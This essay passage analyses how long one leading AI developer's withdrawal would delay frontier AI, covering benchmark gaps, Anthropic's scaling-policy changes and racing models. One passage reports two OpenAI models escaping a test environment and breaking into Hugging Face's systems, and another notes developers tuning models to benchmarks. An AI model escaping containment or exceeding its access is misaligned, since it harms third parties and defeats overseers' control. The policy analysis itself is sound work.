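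But unlike particle accelerators, AI attracts investors who expect to get rich from it, and governments think it could decide wars. In 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects, much of it on data centres for AI. Neural networks languished when only a few university groups were interested in them. With this much money in the field, researchers are unlikely to overlook a working training method for twelve years.

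This is a good reply, and it makes a long period of neglect hard to imagine unless governments impose one. But the argument now rests on the present state of one industry rather than on a law of technology. Investors can change their minds, and governments can change what is profitable. Funding also doesn't guarantee that anyone will have the necessary ideas. Ogburn observed that people urgently wanted to stop babies dying long before anyone knew how. If Anthropic is right that developers make most of their progress by scaling up and fixing what breaks, few such ideas are missing, and the money should bring advanced AI sooner. Otherwise, the wait could be longer than one would expect from the spending.

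### Arrival in what form

Barnett and colleagues think that the form of AI is largely fixed as well. They argue that AI that replaces workers will beat AI that assists them in the long run, because a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. This is a reasonable argument about which product wins where the law allows both, but it is little help in predicting which comes first or how safe either will be. Drago's *Technocalvinism* (2025) rejects total determinism and defends differential technological development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to more dangerous ones.

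One comparison that Barnett and colleagues use supports Drago's argument. Vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes, each with a lens, an iris and a retina. But in vertebrates the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which creates a blind spot that octopuses don't have. Two developers could likewise build equally capable systems when only one of them can control the system it builds.

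Bostrom's conjecture supports the claim that advanced AI will arrive eventually if research continues. Dafoe's theory supports the claim that powerful technologies will arrive in broad outline, and sooner when rivalry is intense. Neither gives a company much reason to think a rival would replace it within a year or two. Simultaneous discovery does, if several well-funded rivals are already working on the same thing, but how long a replacement would take depends on those rivals.

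## How long one leading developer's withdrawal would delay the frontier

A rough first estimate of the delay is the gap in time between the leading developer and the next one. If a rival will have an equally good model in two months, the leader's departure should delay the frontier by about two months. This estimate ignores how the departure would affect the rival, but it uses a gap that people have measured.

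### The gap to the next developer

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then overtook it, the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for 100 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two explanations, both probably true: GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a long time to match, and competition has since become much fiercer, with smaller jumps coming faster.

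The seven-week figure is for a single model, though, and the model that overtakes it often comes from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, then OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company led for more than six months without a break.

A better use of the data is to exclude one company's models and see when another developer matched their scores. The results below are for the OpenAI models that set records between August 2025 and March 2026, calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates.

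| OpenAI model | Released | Score | First rival to reach that score | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.5 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 154.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.9 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 |

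The median delay is 70 days. Removing Anthropic instead barely changes the frontier, because on these scores an OpenAI or Google model matched or beat Anthropic's best throughout the period. The lead can change quickly, however. By September, a different index, from Artificial Analysis (2026), ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second.

These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex and scored 0.3 points less, which is about a week of progress at that year's pace. Counting the two as equal would reduce the 70 days in the table to zero. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results come in. In June, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by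 one point, but in Epoch's later table GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points. Epoch also acknowledges that developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

The measured gap between developers also depends on the date. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, the model reached a score that the leaders had passed two weeks earlier. By mid-June Google had released nothing that scored higher, so its measured gap had grown to four months. Google was between releases, and its researchers are very unlikely to have fallen that far behind.

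Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score had to be higher than the earlier model's. Another analysis found a gap of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't easily train for. The open-weight gap may be more relevant to misuse, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copies. But the next company to reach the frontier is more likely to be one of the leader's close competitors.

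### Models that outsiders haven't seen

All these gaps depend on release dates, and companies have better models than the ones they release. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

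Anthropic may have had its own hidden lead. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners. OpenAI then held the top score on Epoch's index from 23 April until at least mid-June. Anyone who relied on the index would have concluded that Anthropic was behind, even though it had a powerful model that the public couldn't use.

The gap between public releases understates the leader's real lead if the leader is holding back more than its rival, and overstates it if the rival is holding back more. The gap between unreleased models is the one that matters for the risk of losing control, because a model can be dangerous before release, as the prototype that broke into Hugging Face was.

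### From a gap to a delay

Suppose the leader would reach some dangerous capability in T months and the next developer is g months behind. At its old speed the follower would need T + g months. If the leader's withdrawal changes the follower's speed to v times what it was, the follower needs (T + g)/v months, so

delay = (T + g)/v − T

With g at two months, the delay in months comes out like this:

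| Follower's new speed (v) | T = 6 months | T = 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.05 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The original gap adds to the delay only once, while the effect of a change in the follower's speed builds up over the whole period. Over two years, a 20% slowdown adds much more delay than the original gap. A follower that becomes just over 8% faster cancels the delay, and one that speeds up by more than that reaches the same point before the leader would have. If the withdrawing company was only level with its rivals, g is zero and the delay depends entirely on v.

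Treating v as a constant is a simplification, because a rival might slow down for a few months after losing the competitor it was chasing, then speed up once it had hired that competitor's staff. The formula also assumes that the leader would have stayed in front for the whole period, a strong assumption given how often the lead changes.

By the earlier formula, delays of this length add only modest safety. If each year of delay removes 20% of the rival's risk, a delay of 0.8 months removes about 1% of it, 3.4 months about 6%, and 8.5 months about 14%. So it matters whether v is nearer to 0.8 or 1.05.

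### What followers would lose

Followers benefit from the leader's papers, former staff and model outputs. They also benefit from knowing that an approach works, which saves them from spending large sums on one that doesn't.

OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched o1-preview on several benchmarks. The gap of about four months is very short. DeepSeek may already have been working on the same idea, but OpenAI's result would still have made it easier for DeepSeek to commit chips and people to that work.

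According to Epoch's figures, open-weight models were an average of three months behind the frontier from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months behind in early 2026, even though the frontier had advanced a long way. One would expect such a steady lag if the followers depended on the leaders, but also if everyone were getting better chips and reading the same research.

The closest rival would probably lose the least from the leader's withdrawal. A developer two months behind can't get far by copying the leader's answers, and if Anthropic stopped, everyone else could still copy OpenAI and Google. The loss of spillover is therefore more likely to slow distant followers than the company that would take the leader's place.

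Competitive pressure affects close rivals more. GPT-4 led for almost a year, during which OpenAI released nothing that beat it on Epoch's index. After Claude 3 Opus took the lead, 16 more models took it in just over two years. OpenAI may have hurried once it had a rival to beat. But the gap after GPT-4 also reflects how long it took to find the next big improvement, and the dates alone don't show how much each factor mattered.

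Gan's model quantifies this effect, with the two remaining labs cutting capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. If progress fell in proportion, v would be 0.7, and the delay with T at 24 months would be about 13 months. That estimate is surely too high for a real withdrawal, because research doesn't slow in exact proportion to computing power and the lab that holds back in Gan's model keeps its chips.

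### What followers would gain

Chips are the most valuable thing a departing company could leave behind. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an informal estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it grows only three- to fourfold. If that is roughly right, the company's chips would not sit idle for long. The largest cloud companies are also on course to spend $770 billion on capital projects in 2026. If the departing company rented computing power from one of them, its rivals could rent it instead.

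If one of three equal companies closes and its chips go to the other two, each survivor has 50% more computing power. When T is 24 months, each needs to turn that into only about 8% more speed to eliminate the delay. That seems quite achievable, although many of the chips would be used to serve the closed company's customers rather than for research.

Staff could also move to rivals. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus expected the order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. But those researchers would have been leaving because of a hostile government. If a company stopped because it thought its own work too dangerous, many of its employees might agree and refuse to do the same work elsewhere.

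Investors' reaction is harder to predict. They had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and some of the money it would have raised could go to its competitors. But they might also ask why a company worth that much had withdrawn. Marcus thought the June order would make them doubt whether American AI companies were a safe investment. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted on his blog, thezvi, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that one good effect of the order was to raise doubts that hold back funding for ever-bigger models.

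Much depends on how the company withdraws. If it shuts down, its rivals can pick up everything it had. If it stops training more capable models but keeps selling its existing ones, it keeps most of its customers and can pay its staff to do alignment research on its own chips. Irving's plan for a lone pause works this way. It would make v lower than a complete shutdown would, as long as customers would pay for an ageing model.

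### When Anthropic's best models went offline

A US government order created something close to a natural experiment in 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of security partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

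The order took a leading model off the market for nearly three weeks, but it did not stop Anthropic from developing AI. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), customers could still use its other models. While the order was in force, the company trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. By early September it led the Artificial Analysis index with Fable 5.1, so any damage to its research was too small to keep it from first place there.

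The order did affect development in one respect, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Dean Ball, a former policy adviser to the Trump administration, said this plausibly made it, by accident, "the first regulation on recursive self-improvement". Yo Shavit of OpenAI warned that his colleagues on visas might soon lose access to internal models and be unable to do their jobs. If researchers depend on these models as much as he suggested, losing access could slow development considerably. But three weeks was too short to tell, and Anthropic gives no figure for how much work it lost.

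Rivals' behaviour in those weeks is weak evidence about v. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, four days after the order, and Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reported that a Chinese model had matched a top American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks just as the ban ended. Such models take months to train, so their developers must have done nearly all of the work before 12 June. Nolan reported that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the order against Anthropic. Rivals might be much freer if a company withdrew by choice.

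The episode better shows how the gap varies between abilities. The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave eight other models the same exploit task, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. For that task, withdrawing the leader's best model caused no delay. There was a real gap for other tasks, which Mythos 5 could, by Anthropic's account, do better than any other model.

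The restricted release of Mythos Preview shows even more clearly that delaying a model's release is different from delaying its development. The public waited about two months, from April to June, for a model of the same class. During that time Mythos Preview was already having a large effect on the world, because Anthropic's partners were using it to find and fix bugs. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

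Restricting Mythos Preview also kept its answers from most people who might have wanted to train on them. But Anthropic announced that the model could find software flaws by itself, so the basic result wasn't secret. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later in April, too soon for the announcement to have affected it much. A better test would compare how quickly rivals matched Mythos Preview with how quickly they matched similar models that anyone could query, though even then one case wouldn't prove much.

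### Whether Anthropic made OpenAI hurry

In 2023 people argued about the reverse case, in which a new competitor speeds up the frontier. Critics thought Anthropic's entry was pushing OpenAI to go faster. They pointed out that Google was not yet a serious rival in chatbots, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have held back ChatGPT, and then GPT-4, for longer. One critic guessed that Anthropic's existence over nine months had brought powerful AI three to five months closer, mostly because OpenAI had released both products early.

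If nine months of competition achieved what would otherwise have taken 12 to 14 months, OpenAI would have moved at 64% to 75% of its actual speed without Anthropic. With v in that range, a two-month gap and T at 24 months, the formula gives a delay of 11 to 16 months.

A defender of Anthropic's strategy replied that launching a product early doesn't bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. OpenAI's researchers would have kept working if ChatGPT had been held back, and GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much when it arrived. Policymakers would also have started paying attention later. The critic answered that the early release had attracted money, talent and orders for chips, so its effect would grow over time.

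I think the defender has the stronger case on the numbers, because the estimate of three to five months came mainly from guesses about release dates. But the mechanism the critic describes is real, and ChatGPT did bring a lot of money into the field. Neither side could show how much of that money would have come a few months later anyway.

Even if the critic was right about 2023, the effect would be smaller now. A company that loses its only close competitor has nobody to race against, but OpenAI without Anthropic would still have Google, Meta and several Chinese developers behind it. The defender made a similar point at the time, arguing that one extra competitor had been a bigger worry in mid-2022 than it was after ChatGPT came out.

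In the past, one company's absence could have caused a much longer delay. Many academics were sceptical when researchers first argued that language models would keep improving as they got bigger. Some people who followed the field think that if OpenAI had not bet heavily on the idea, another lab might have taken years to try it on the same scale. By 2026 every leading developer had made the same bet, so one company's withdrawal would cause a much shorter delay.

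### When AI does more of the research

A gap of a few months matters more when progress is faster. Lawfare cites a finding by METR, an institute that tests AI systems, that the length of software tasks AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a model two months behind the leader's can complete tasks about 70% as long, and a model four months behind can complete tasks half as long.

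AI may also be speeding up research. Shumaker's *Anthropic's Call for a Global AI Pause*, a law firm's summary of Anthropic's June figures, reports that a typical engineer at the company was adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic accepted that this overstated the gain in productivity, and the median employee in an internal poll estimated that gain at about fourfold. People are not very good at judging their own productivity, and faster coding doesn't help much when a shortage of chips is holding up experiments. But if research as a whole became four times faster, two months would be enough for work that used to take eight.

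Help from AI doesn't automatically lengthen the delay. If the follower goes through the same stages as the leader, two months later and with the same help from AI, it will reach every later milestone two months later as well. But T gets shorter as AI does more of the work. The leader might be six months from a dangerous capability instead of 24, which leaves less time for a change in the followers' speed to matter. In the table above, the delay at v = 0.8 drops from 8.5 months to 4.

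The leader's withdrawal could delay the frontier by longer than the gap between the companies' public models suggests. Suppose the leader has kept its best model for its own researchers and used it to do eight months' worth of work in two. A rival with weaker tools could need much longer than two months to repeat that work. But the rival would catch up sooner if the departing company licensed its best model to others, or if its former employees explained how they built it.

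The value of the extra months also depends on who uses them. Safety researchers with good AI assistants might get a lot done in two months, but a legislature probably wouldn't finish its hearings in that time.

### Published estimates of the delay

Lifland's group expects Anthropic's six-week postponement, a small and temporary version of withdrawal, to delay the frontier by two or three days, about 6% of the postponement's length. At the same ratio, a 24-month halt would delay the frontier by roughly six weeks.

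The effect of a six-week postponement shouldn't simply be scaled up to estimate the effect of a permanent withdrawal. Anthropic can do plenty of other research while it waits to start pre-training, and it can make up some of the lost time afterwards. A company that left for good would do neither, but its departure would also send customers, staff and chips to its competitors, which a six-week postponement doesn't do.

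Six weeks is at least in the same range as the two-month gap in Epoch's data. The delay would be much longer only if the remaining developers slowed down noticeably after losing one of several competitors and gaining some of its resources. That could happen, especially if the company that withdrew kept its chips and staff. If they don't slow down, premise 2 is close to true for a single leading firm, so it matters more how careful the next firm would be.

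## Whether a less careful builder would take the lead

If a leader's withdrawal delays the frontier by only two months, it does harm even if the successor is only slightly more dangerous. Suppose a rival is certain to take over and, as in the earlier illustrations, each year of delay removes 20% of the risk, so two months remove about 3%. Stopping then makes catastrophe more likely if the rival is over 3.4% more dangerous than the company it replaces. If there is a 10% chance that nobody takes over, that threshold rises to about 15%. Whether a single leading firm reduces the risk by stopping therefore depends almost entirely on how careful it is compared with the next one.

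### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The policy tied each level of model ability to a set of safeguards. Its central promise, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models whenever the company couldn't meet the required safeguards.

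The promise always had an exception, which grew over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

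Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the promise to pause. In it, the company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while the more careful companies would no longer be in a position to study how to make AI safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

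The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments include keeping its existing protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons. Its recommendations for the industry include security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, which Anthropic no longer promises to achieve alone. Anthropic (2026) said that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action, citing a report by the research institute RAND that found the highest standard of security is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

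Anthropic now also publishes non-binding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It has in effect written a procedure for using the argument that somebody else will build AI anyway. If it thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, it must explain the comparison in the risk report. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve.

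### When Anthropic would still hold back

An appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, still sets out three commitments that depend on competitors.

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
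- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but may not delay.

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to wait when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Yet Anthropic describes that situation in its own reasoning, and the short leads on public benchmarks suggest it is likely. The first commitment also limits any delay to the length of the lead, so a company two months ahead could wait two months at most. Because rivals keep their best models private, that company would also have trouble getting clear evidence that it was ahead.

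The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. Under the July wording, a model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. If AI were doing much of the research but overall progress did not speed up, the second test would not be met. Since April the policy has also allowed for pauses outside the three cases, and Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" one. That is a statement of intent, and outsiders cannot tell in advance what would trigger a pause.

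Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that the old promise made Anthropic's judgment worse. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have required safeguards the company couldn't build in time, so staff had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without a pause, possibly of years, or restrictions that would slow the company just as much.

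He also doubts that one company pausing alone would alert others to the danger. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a company that stopped to look deluded, and he thinks an offer of a draw is usually most credible from the player who is winning. But he doesn't rule out a lone pause, and he has a private document on the circumstances that would justify one. He thinks nobody can yet define those circumstances well enough to make a binding promise.

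This is a strong argument against fixed triggers that a company sets years in advance, but a much weaker one against pausing. Accepting it also leaves the decision to people who have a great deal to lose by stopping.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei has a more ambitious reason for staying at the front. He thinks a careful company can make its rivals more careful, and in his November essay he rejects the idea that the "Race to the Top" means building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. A careful company publishes safety techniques that its rivals can use and attracts staff they would like to hire. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

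If he is right, a careful company that stays makes its rivals' AI safer as well as its own, and a company that leaves gives up that influence. He says the strategy works better for the leading company but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei puts no figure on either effect. If each year of delay still cuts the risk by 20%, a company that brings dangerous AI forward by six months has to make everyone's AI about 10% safer to offset the lost time. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for being first. A careful developer might do more good as a close second, where it would keep some of the influence and do less to speed up everyone else.

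As evidence of good faith, Amodei points to times when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his statement that the company held back Mythos for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Those choices probably cost Anthropic money. But Amodei chose the examples himself, and a company can make many such sacrifices and still advance the frontier.

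### A race in which safety costs speed

Why would the developers with the weakest protections set the pace? The best-known formal answer is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice*, which first circulated in 2013. The race in their model goes like this:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A large μ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.
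2. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so safety costs speed.
4. That AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
5. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. The authors call e "enmity". At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same s, and one of them considers cutting it by a small amount δ. Its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than letting a rival win. Against that, in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less likely to be safe by δ. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, which gives

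s = μ/(ne)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. With μ at 1, the risk of disaster comes out as follows.

| Enmity (e) | Risk with five teams | Risk with four teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0% |

In this case, a team never does harm by leaving the race. With fewer competitors, each remaining team is more likely to win without cutting corners, so it has more to lose by cutting them.

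The result changes if every team knows every other team's capability. Then only the top two matter. To overtake a leader that is Δ ahead, the runner-up has to accept a safety level at least Δ lower than the leader's. It won't bother if it would rather see the leader win safely, so the leader can afford a safety level of

s = Δ/e

again up to a maximum of 1. Take three teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.65, and enmity of 0.5. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk is 60%. If the leader drops out, the new leader is only 0.05 ahead and the risk jumps to 90%. If the runner-up drops out instead, the lead grows to 0.25 and the risk falls to 50%.

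So the model can support Anthropic's reasoning only when the teams behind the leader are closer to each other than to the leader. The model assumes that capabilities are random, which makes the gap between first and second the same on average as the gap between second and third, so the leader's exit doesn't change the average risk. If a company is level with its nearest rival and both are well ahead of the rest, its exit would lower the risk.

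In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, c. It then chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)), so more capable teams are also safer, because they can take more precautions and still compete. Teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own, but that isn't possible in the AI industry, where public leaderboards compare models.

The model is hard to use in defence of a particular company because all its teams have the same values and fear disaster equally. They differ in how careful they are only because they differ in how far ahead they are, or think they are. A defender can reply that real companies have different values, and that if a company with low enmity dropped out, a more hostile one would take its place. That may be true of some companies, but Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which implies high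 enmity towards at least some rivals. The teams in the model also know exactly how dangerous their AI is, but real developers disagree about that, and the one that most underestimates the danger may well race hardest.

### Whether a company can vouch for its own care

How a leader compares with the builder that would replace it depends on how the leader will behave later, when the pressure is greater, and any promises it has broken are evidence of how it will behave then.

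Mowshowitz thinks that if Anthropic wasn't going to keep its promise, it was right to drop it openly, but he objects that people had relied on it. A critic wrote that the 2023 policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, another critic, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, now accepts that the early text and many employees' statements made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be.

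In a similar earlier case, many people understood from Anthropic's staff that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and later it did. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to keep using the excuse that its rivals are worse, however large the risk becomes.

Two such episodes suggest that Anthropic's employees have been too optimistic about how it would behave once caution put it at a disadvantage, though they don't show that it is less careful than OpenAI or Google. Anyone who argues that Anthropic should stay in front because it is careful should make some allowance for that optimism.

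Williams and Freund are milder. They never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to an empty promise. But they point out that under the old rules, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. They also worry that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its published reports. And if the real problem is that no company can realistically act alone, they argue, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

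The most prominent attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories accuse the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They also accuse it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", which doesn't fit the February change well, since Anthropic announced that change with a long explanation.

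Some signatories think AI could kill everyone, while others, such as Guillaume Verdon, want it built as fast as possible. They can't all be making the same argument about risk. The statement's only comparison of Anthropic with its rivals is the complaint that Anthropic alone presents itself as an AI safety company. Somebody could sign it and still believe that whichever company took Anthropic's place would be worse.

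Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, warning about a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The next day, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion by selling shares, so it had a very large financial interest in believing that the world was safer with it in front. Its rivals have the same kind of interest. If five developers each stay in the race because they think the other four are less careful, at least four of them are wrong.

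People who have worked at more than one company can better compare them, but there are few such people and they disagree. Jacob Coxon spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. If he is right, the two companies may behave more alike than their policies suggest.

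### How developers compare

The broadest outside comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers nine developers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66) and led five of the six categories. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with scores of 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33. No company got an A in any category.

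The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, and its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, both signed the statement that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. This is not a contradiction, because a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough, as Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. But the argument for staying in front requires only that the company be the best of the alternatives.

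The index is a reasonable guide to what companies disclose and what procedures they have. It relies on public data and on information from the companies, so it favours developers that publish a lot, even if they don't follow their own procedures very well. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral made a different objection, arguing that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safeguards. That is a fair point about ordinary business use, but a terrorist who downloads a model won't add safeguards.

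The scores so far also don't support the claim that the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been setting records on the public benchmarks, while the three companies with failing grades have not. The race model could explain this, because in it teams with more capability can be more careful without falling behind. If so, the leaders' better grades partly reflect their position, and the next company to lead might become more careful once it was in front, or less careful if a rival was close behind.

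A high score is only weak evidence of a low risk of catastrophe. That risk also depends on how models behave in untested situations, and on whether the developer notices a problem and stops. OpenAI had the best score for risk assessment, yet two of its models broke into Hugging Face.

The index isn't precise enough to detect a difference of 3% or even 15% in the risk of catastrophe, but it does suggest that it matters which company takes the lead next. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI or Google would probably take the lead, and there is only weak evidence that either is more dangerous than Anthropic. If all three stopped and nobody else did, the remaining builders would include every company that failed the index, and there would be much stronger reason to fear a careless successor.

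## How other firms and governments respond when one firm holds back

If the next company in line is only slightly more dangerous than the leader, a small chance of prompting other developers or a government to act can be enough to make stopping the safer choice. Suppose the leading company's AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe. If the company stops, a rival takes over two months later, and each year of delay removes 20% of the risk, as before. If the rival is 5% more dangerous, stopping reduces the risk overall as long as there is more than a 3% chance that it prompts a response that halves the risk. If the rival is 15% more dangerous, that chance has to be above 20%. But rivals might also respond by hurrying, and an equal chance that this raises the risk by half would cancel the benefit.

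### What a lone pause might set off

In June 2026, after Anthropic wrote that a lone pause would accomplish much less than a joint one, people argued online about a proposal that it pause anyway for three months. Anthropic would put all its resources into safety research and let outsiders verify the pause. It would say publicly that it might otherwise create an AI nobody could control, and ask other labs to join. The proposer thought this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had both said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too". Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers might carry on, but they could not catch up much in three months.

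The main mechanism is what economists call a costly signal. A company loses little by issuing a warning, which may even advertise how powerful its products are. If it stops, it loses revenue and part of its lead, so it would be unlikely to stop unless it believed its own warning. The signal works only if outsiders can see what the company gave up and can't think of a better explanation for the decision, such as a disappointing model or a shortage of money.

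The closest real case is Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, responded by calling for a German AI safety institute. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the disclosure also prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. The June proposer thought that Anthropic's decision to hold the model back had caused a stronger reaction than the model's hacking ability, but that is hard to establish because Anthropic announced both at once. When the US government restricted a frontier model in June, it started with Anthropic's, so a company that alarms regulators may be the first one they restrict.

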